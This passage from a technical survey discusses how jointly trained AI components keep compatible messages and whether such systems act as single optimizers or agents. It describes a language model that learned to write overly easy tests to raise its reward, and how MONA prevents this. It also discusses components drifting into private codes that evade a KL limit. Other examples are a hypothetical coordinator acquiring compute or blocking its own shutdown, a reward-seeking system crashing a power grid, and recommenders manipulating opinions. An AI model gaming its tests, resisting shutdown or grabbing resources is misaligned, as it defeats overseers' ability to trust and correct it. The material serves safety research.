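Matching the formats removed about two-thirds of the drop (12.1 points), so most of the damage came from differences in prompts and formatting. The team then aligned the new agent by training it to imitate its predecessor's messages in 500 conversations until it was within the usual limit. This removed another 3.3 points of the drop and raised the later accuracy by 8.5 points.

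The experiment shows that preparation makes replacement much easier. It does not show that limiting each update also made replacement easier, because it includes no swap in a team trained without the limit.

A KL limit can also miss important changes because it applies to an average. Suppose an agent said "left" 99.9% of the time in a certain situation and an update reduced this to 0.1%. The KL divergence for each such message would be about 6.9. If the situation arises in one message in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.007, so the agent could reverse the word's meaning and stay within TeamTR's limit. Small changes can also add up because each limit is relative to the agent's latest version. Ten updates in the same direction could raise the probability of a choice from 50% to above 95%. A penalty relative to a fixed reference model would resist this drift but could also miss the rare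 reversal.

### Training with varied partners

A private code works only with partners that use it, so developers can discourage such codes by changing the partners during training. In the earlier y = 2x example, suppose the upstream component sends z = ax to a frozen partner that computes 1.9z. It learns a ≈ 1.05, which compensates for the partner's error. If it trains equally with partners that compute 1.9z, 2z and 2.1z, it learns a ≈ 0.998, close to the intended value of 1. The component can still adapt to any error that all its partners share.

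*Other-Play*, a method that Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced in 2020, creates this variety without a collection of partners. They illustrate it with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Two agents that train together typically settle on one of the nine, but agents from separate runs usually settle on different ones. If each agent picks one of the nine at random, the two match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11.

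During Other-Play training, the program randomly relabels the nine equivalent levers for one player. The players can no longer agree on one of them, so the best choice is the lever that pays 0.9. The pair gives up a tenth of the maximum reward, but each player can now cooperate with a stranger trained in the same way. The method also improved cooperation between separately trained agents in Hanabi. However, the developers have to know which labels are interchangeable, which is much harder to tell for English sentences than for identical levers.

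Developers can also vary the retrievers or language models directly, as Feng and colleagues did with three frozen partners. Training with several retrievers might help Fang and Glass's search planner, which lost some of its advantage with retrievers it had not trained with. Each additional partner takes more computation. Training with varied partners encourages a component to send messages that many partners can use, but it does not ensure that the messages are true or, if the components exchange vectors, that people can read them.

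### Fitting new encoders to old ones

Upgrading a search system's encoders makes its index stale, and while the company recomputes the document vectors, the index contains both old and new ones. Wang, Qin and Zhang (2026), in *RELAY*, train the new encoders one at a time so that the system works throughout the change:

1. Train the new query encoder to find the right documents among the old vectors.
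2. Freeze the new query encoder and train the new document encoder to work with it.
3. Replace the old document vectors with new ones, while the same query encoder searches both.
4. Optionally, freeze the new document vectors and train the query encoder a little more.

This was tested on searches for images that match a caption. The table gives the percentage of searches that ranked the right image first. "Joint" means that the new query and document encoders were trained together, with no attempt to fit the old vectors.

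| Upgrade | Old system | Joint query encoder, old vectors | RELAY query encoder, old vectors | Joint, all vectors new | RELAY, all vectors new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, retrained | 61.05 | 67.45 | 71.28 | 74.02 | 73.46 |
| CLIP to Qwen 2B | 50.09 | 0.06 | 59.74 | 73.15 | 72.18 |
| Qwen 2B to Qwen 8B | 61.05 | 0.03 | 69.71 | 75.58 | 75.57 |

In a swap test with learned vectors, the jointly trained query encoders from the last two upgrades did no better with the old vectors than picking an image at random. Joint training may not have caused this, because the old and new encoders came from different models, whose vectors need not have anything in common. When both came from the same model, the jointly trained query encoder beat the old system even with the old vectors. A shared starting point can therefore keep components compatible, as in the y = 2x example.

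RELAY's query encoders improved results by 8.7 to 10.2 points before any document vectors changed. After the full upgrade, RELAY was within a point of joint training in every case and used 15% to 34% fewer GPU-hours, partly because each step updates only one encoder. This is good evidence that compatibility need not reduce accuracy much, although the table's figures come from one run per upgrade.

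An index that mixes old and new vectors can still reduce accuracy. Partway through the change from CLIP to Qwen, RELAY's accuracy fell to 36.6%, below that of the old system. The new vectors tended to get different scores from the old ones, so documents from one version could displace relevant documents from the other. Wang and colleagues fixed most of the problem by adjusting each version's scores separately, which raised the lowest accuracy to 59.0% without changing any vectors.

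RELAY ensures that a new component can use the old vectors. It does not make the vectors readable, and any flaw in the old vectors also shapes the new query encoder.

### Judging steps by foresight

An outcome reward gives an early step credit for everything that follows, including results that come from a trick. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the step at time t to increase

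r_t + r_(t+1) + r_(t+2) + …,

the sum of the current and later rewards. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) trains it to increase

r_t + approval_t,

where approval_t is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be. The overseer can think far ahead, but the agent gets no extra credit if the step later turns out better than the overseer expected.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded based on whether the program passed the tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, so its reward rose without the programs improving. With MONA, the reward for writing tests depended on a judgement of the tests themselves, not on whether the program later passed them, and the model did not learn to make the tests easier.

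The tests are a message from one step to the next, so the same idea could apply to messages between components. If a navigator writes "left" for a right turn, an overseer who reads the message will disapprove, even if the driver has learned to respond by turning right. The navigator also gets no reward for hidden content, because its benefit appears only in later results. These protections weaken if the overseer learns from those results which messages to approve.

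MONA protects readability and correctness only as far as the overseer can judge them, and it does not make the next component use the message. It also loses some of the benefit of joint training, because a component gets no reward for sending a message that would help for a reason the overseer does not understand.

### Properties and costs compared

The costs below come from different tasks, so they do not rank the techniques.

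| Technique | What it preserves | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing a component | That component's behaviour, and earlier tests of it | 13.8% lower recall in EGR; complete failure with a frozen robot backbone |
| Taking turns | A fixed partner during each turn | No comparison with simultaneous training in CoGR |
| Stopping the gradient | The upstream component's existing knowledge | About 20% more training computation for the robot's extra loss |
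| Loss on the message | Correctness, if the loss uses true labels | None in EGR, where recall improved |
| KL limit | Similarity to earlier behaviour, including wording | 11% more tokens in TeamTR, mainly for fresh runs |
| Varied partners | Ability to work with strangers | A tenth of the maximum reward in the lever game |
| Fitting new encoders to old ones | Use of existing vectors | 0.01 to 0.97 points of accuracy in RELAY, with less training time |
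| Judging by foresight | Readability and correctness, as far as the overseer can judge | Depends on the overseer; no general figure |

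## Whether a jointly trained system is a single optimizer

Calling a jointly trained system a single optimizer could mean that training is one optimization process, that the trained system itself searches for ways to reach a goal, or that the whole system behaves as one agent. These claims need different evidence, and the first does not imply the other two. Components can also exchange clear, correct messages and still work together towards one goal.

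An argument from joint training to a single agent with far-reaching goals needs at least five steps:

1. Joint training adjusts every component to improve one objective.
2. It therefore finds the combination of behaviours that serves that objective best.
3. A system that training has fitted to an objective pursues that objective when it runs.
4. The components pursue it together, so that some make up for a disturbance to another.
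5. The goal extends beyond the current task.

A system could be an agent without the last step, but that step matters most for safety. A translator whose goal ends with the current sentence gains nothing by acquiring money or influence.

### When several updates form one gradient

If two components with weights w₁ and w₂ share a loss L, the joint gradient is just their separate gradients side by side:

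∇L = (∂L/∂w₁, ∂L/∂w₂).

One program can update two jointly trained components, or a separate program can update each. Either way, the new weights are identical if the data, step size and timing are the same, so "one optimizer" and "several optimizers with the same goal" describe the same arithmetic. This also holds for language models that share a reward, because the policy gradient estimates each model's part of the same joint gradient.

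Components with different losses need a further test. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, treat them as players in a game, where player i controls w_i and tries to lower its own loss ℓ_i. The combined update follows

ξ = (∂ℓ₁/∂w₁, …, ∂ℓ_n/∂w_n).

If ξ is the gradient of a single function, its entries must satisfy

∂ξ_i/∂w_j = ∂ξ_j/∂w_i

for every pair of weights, because the order of differentiation does not change a second derivative. The table of all these derivatives is the *Jacobian* of ξ, so the condition says that the Jacobian is symmetric. If it is symmetric everywhere, a single function exists, and the components form a *potential game*. Balduzzi and colleagues call this table the Hessian, while Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, a longer version of the work, call it the Jacobian.

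Suppose one component controls x and has the loss xy, while another controls y and has the loss −xy. Combining each component's gradient of its own loss gives ξ = (y, −x). The cross-derivatives of ξ are 1 and −1, and because they differ, ξ is not the gradient of any single function. With very small steps, the weights circle the origin forever.

However, the cross-derivatives can be symmetric even when the components have opposite losses. For example, if the losses are x² + y² and −(x² + y²), then ξ = (2x, −2y), which is the gradient of x² − y². Conversely, if two components share a loss but one learns at half the speed, their cross-derivatives no longer match, although every small step still lowers the shared loss. Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a broader definition of potential games that allows for such differences in scale.

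Many real systems combine a shared score with separate penalties. If a penalty depends only on the weights of the component it applies to, developers could add it to the shared loss without changing any update, so the combined update is still the gradient of one function. But in the question-answering system of Chen and colleagues, the selector loses a point for repeating a document, and the rewriter does not share that penalty. How often the selector repeats a document may depend on the sub-questions the rewriter wrote. If so, the selector's gradient depends on the rewriter's weights in a way that has no counterpart in the rewriter's gradient, and the combined update is generally not the gradient of one function.

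### How a stop-gradient breaks the symmetry

A small example shows what happens when developers block a loss at an interface. An upstream component has one weight, a, and its own loss, ½(a − 1)². A downstream component has the weight b, and the final loss is ½(ab − 2)². If both components learn from the sum of the losses, the gradients are:

- for a: (a − 1) + b(ab − 2)
- for b: a(ab − 2)

The derivative of the first with respect to b and the derivative of the second with respect to a are both 2ab − 2, so the Jacobian is symmetric, as it must be for a single loss.

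A stop-gradient removes the final loss from the upstream update, leaving only a − 1. The derivative of this update with respect to b is 0 everywhere, but the derivative of the downstream update with respect to a is still 2ab − 2, which equals 2 at the solution a = 1, b = 2. These two derivatives would have to be equal if the combined update were the gradient of a single function, so no such function exists.

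Training still reaches the solution, because the upstream weight moves to 1 by itself and the downstream weight adapts to it. Knowledge insulation in robots has the same structure.

*Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses the same test of cross-derivatives to prove a general version of this result for a family of methods that learn from unlabelled data. The developers of BYOL, one such method, had conjectured that no loss existed for which their procedure was ordinary gradient descent. The paper also shows that, when these methods converge, they generally avoid the useless solution that would bring the original loss to zero. A stop-gradient can therefore be valuable because training does not minimise the original loss.

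*Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a system simultaneously learns features and the weights that use them. Its training targets come from its own current predictions and change as it learns, so the loss has no proper gradient field. Researchers can still work out where such training will end by finding the points where the *semi-gradient*, the update that remains after the stop-gradient, is zero, as *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) does.

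### A better convention that gradient steps miss

Even a perfectly shared objective does not make training choose the best combination of behaviours. Suppose two components each choose option 1 or option 2. The system earns 10 if both choose option 1, 6 if both choose option 2, and 0 if they differ. If the components choose option 1 with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is

J = 10pq + 6(1 − p)(1 − q),

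and its gradient is (16q − 6, 16p − 6).

If both probabilities start at 0.1, J is 4.96 and each entry of the gradient is −4.4. With a step size of 0.01, the first step lowers both probabilities to 0.056 and raises J to 5.38. Further steps take the probabilities to 0 and J to 6, where training stops. Joint and separate updates give the same numbers at every step.

The components do try option 1 during training. But at the start, each component's partner chooses option 2 nine times out of ten, so choosing option 1 earns only 1 on average, while choosing option 2 earns 5.4. Even if both components raised their probabilities of choosing option 1 together from 0, the average reward would first fall from 6 to 3.75, at p = q = 0.375, and would not exceed 6 until both probabilities exceeded 0.75.

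A program that compares the four joint choices immediately finds the reward of 10. A single controller with a separate probability for each pair of choices can also reach it by gradient steps, because it can make "both choose 1" more likely without making mismatches more likely. But joint search soon requires a lot of computation, since ten components with ten options each have ten billion joint choices.

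Gradient methods can reliably find local optima but not global ones, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out. Which optimum they reach depends on where they start. If both probabilities had started at 0.4 instead of 0.1, the same updates would have led to 10. Joint training may therefore produce a convention that no planner would have chosen for the whole system.

### Search inside the trained system

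*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on how the system works, not on how well its behaviour fits some purpose. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

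"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training program the *base optimizer* and its criterion the *base objective*. If training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls the model a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*.

The jointly trained bird classifier does not pursue a goal, even though the whole system learned from a single combined loss. Gradient descent searched for good weights during training, but at run time the classifier only turns a photograph into a label. It does not try out different actions or do anything to make the next photograph easier to classify.

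A self-driving car might have a detector trained on labelled images, a forecaster trained on recorded traffic, and a hand-written planner that scores a thousand possible paths for safety and progress and picks the best. No training signal connected these parts, yet the system contains an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

The definition also includes very limited searches, such as that of the 1998 cheque reader, which compared possible readings and chose the one with the lowest total penalty. Finding a search inside a system is therefore weak evidence of how far its goal extends.

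Joint training and run-time search can occur together. MuZero's developers trained its networks jointly and built them into a program that searches through possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues are more concerned about searches that training produces, without anyone designing them, because they help with the task. In 2019 they wrote that the conditions under which this happens were very poorly understood. A search could also be spread across components. When a generator proposes answers and an evaluator rejects them until one is good enough, the loop searches for an acceptable answer even if neither model compares alternatives by itself.

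If a trained system performs search, its objective may differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or red things, and either objective would earn the same reward until it met a blue door. In a jointly trained pair, one component could learn the first objective and its partner the second, and the difference would not affect their shared reward as long as all the doors were red.

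### Whether components make up for one another

A system could also behave like a single optimizer without containing an identifiable search. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to reach a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. A program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent is one example, because later steps correct its estimate if someone overwrites it mid-run. A building crew is another, because the builders replace any walls that someone removes overnight.

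By this definition, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system, but a network that recognises faces is not. Meeting the definition is therefore not enough to make something an agent. The definition could still be used to test a composite system, by disturbing one component and seeing whether the others bring the result back towards its target.

The experiments described earlier had mixed results. CoRAG's generator performed well with shuffled documents, but AutoE2E's steering errors compounded, and the route-finding team failed when its members exchanged roles. Training on one objective does not ensure that a system can recover from a disturbance.

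Even CoRAG's robustness need not reflect a common goal, since its generator may depend little on the ranking. A more informative test would leave a component working but make its usual contribution harder. In a simulated kitchen, researchers could block one cook's path to the onions and see whether the other cook starts fetching them. They could then compare the result with that of a pair that did not train together.

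Flint also asks whether a small change can redirect a system to a new target, a property called *retargetability*. Changing a few numbers in a robot's memory might make it carry a vase to a different table. A jointly trained retriever and generator may have no equivalent setting. If a user asks the generator for a summary instead of an answer, the retriever fetches the same documents as long as it still receives the original question.

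A language model that coordinates others is easier to redirect. If a user asks Kimi K2.5's orchestrator to find errors in a report instead of writing one, it can change the instructions it gives every sub-agent. The sub-agents stayed frozen during training, so their common direction on a task comes largely from those instructions.

#### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse chooses to go left or right on ice. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by choosing right and 30% by choosing left. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1,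 these figures swap. A mouse that learns of the change will start choosing left.

Most policies trained by reinforcement learning fail this test after training, because their weights no longer change. Suppose a navigator and a driver learned together to reach destinations, and an engineer then reverses the car's steering. With their weights frozen, both may keep producing the same commands. If joint training resumes, the navigator may swap "left" and "right", or the driver may learn to turn the wheel the other way. The components together with their training process therefore count as an agent, even if the trained components alone do not. Some trained models, however, can adapt without changing their weights, for example by revising a program after reading an error report.

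Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm that identifies agents from such interventions, but it cannot determine whether components with a shared reward form one agent. The algorithm groups decisions by the objectives they respond to, so when a human and a robot share an objective, it merges them into a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake. The algorithm could also merge a team of language models that share one outcome reward, no matter how independently they acted.

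The answer also depends on how finely researchers describe a system. In *actor-critic* reinforcement learning, the actor chooses the actions that the critic rates most highly, and the critic learns to predict the reward. Kenton and colleagues find two agents with different objectives when they describe this system in detail, but a single agent that tries to influence its surroundings to obtain reward when they describe it more coarsely. Both descriptions are accurate. The actor and critic have different losses, so their combined update is generally not the gradient of a single function, but it still makes sense to treat the pair as one agent.

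*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the test for a related reason. Researchers can draw the same causal model with or without separate variables for how each part works, and the algorithm finds an agent only when those variables are included. The paper also notes that the algorithm is theoretical and that researchers can't readily apply it.

A behavioural measure avoids some of these difficulties. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and full use scores 1. By this measure, two fully goal-directed components can form a much less goal-directed pair. In the convention game, random choices earn 4 on average and the best pair of choices earns 10, so a pair stuck at 6 would score (6 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 1/3. Each component alone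 would still score 1, because it cannot do better while its partner keeps choosing option 2.

### What the reward covers, and for how long

The reward determines which consequences training can reinforce. If a question-answering system receives a separate score for each answer, training does not reinforce making later questions easier. If the reward is the number of users who return over the next month, training can reinforce answers that make people more dependent on the system.

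Many reinforcement learning methods also *discount* later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. A reward 50 steps ahead counts for about 0.5% of its value when γ = 0.9 and about 95% when γ = 0.999. Two teams with the same components and the same kind of reward but different values of γ may therefore learn to plan over very different periods.

The reward can encourage behaviour that its designers did not intend. Recommender systems may learn to push people towards extreme views, because people with such views click more predictably. One proposed remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers train this model on past users, its predictions may already reflect how recommendations changed those users' opinions. The recommender could then still learn to influence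 people's opinions, even though they are not an explicit part of its reward.

#### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler argues that a system trained end-to-end can be a single bounded service. For example, a translation system's objective is only to translate the text it receives, however many components the system has. If the objective is limited in space, time and scope and penalises wasted resources and side effects, stronger optimization should narrow what the system can do. Drexler compares such a system to a race car, which cannot carry a busload of passengers.

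Drexler also distinguishes the reinforcement learning program from the model it trains. The program uses the reward to update the model's weights, but the trained model does not necessarily value the reward or try to collect it.

Drexler also argues that a group of services need not act as one agent, because its members can compete with or criticise one another, and users can consult one without the others. This argument is weaker for jointly trained components, because a shared reward removes much of the competition. Drexler adds that fixed functions cannot adapt to another agent's purpose, but joint training can adapt components to each other before developers fix their weights. For these systems, his case depends mainly on keeping the objective bounded.

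Drexler gives the example of a system with internet access that is rewarded for increasing the money in certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid to lower their price. The same training method could produce a harmless translator if the reward and what the system can affect were different.

#### Ngo's coordinating service

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo accepts that many services can be bounded but doubts that the service coordinating them will be. Combining services to perform new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. The coordinator would probably also need arbitrarily long training episodes to learn to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it developed goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them.

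Suppose a coordinator manages a three-month research project and receives a reward only at the end. Securing more computing power in the first week, or preventing someone from shutting down a useful service, might increase its reward. Each service it uses could have a narrow task and still contribute to a much broader plan. Ngo compares the services to the lobes of a brain, which someone could also call "services" even though together they make up an agent.

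Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the coordinator could also be built from bounded services. They would then disagree about whether such a coordinator could compete with a less divided one. Both see a danger that companies will gradually remove people from decisions until a combined system optimises for an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler considers this threat more relevant than others.

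Short episodes reduce the incentive to learn long-term plans, but they do not guarantee that a system will have only short-term goals. After training, a mesa-optimizer's behaviour depends on the objective it learned, which may differ from the reward. Developers can also connect a model trained on short tasks to a memory and run it for months.

#### Group agency without joint training

Components may also act as one agent without having trained together. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes the concern that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals and capabilities that none of them has alone. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that such groups could arise from markets in AI services, because specialised systems need to coordinate.

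Some experimental evidence supports this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports Riedl's finding that language-model agents organised themselves into integrated, goal-directed groups when prompted to consider what the other agents might do. The agents settled into stable roles that nobody had assigned. Changing the prompt produced this coordination without any joint update to the models' weights.

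*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes between new capabilities and new goals that emerge in a group. The two Overcooked cooks who could make soup only together had gained a new capability as a pair, but this does not show that the pair had a goal beyond delivering soup.
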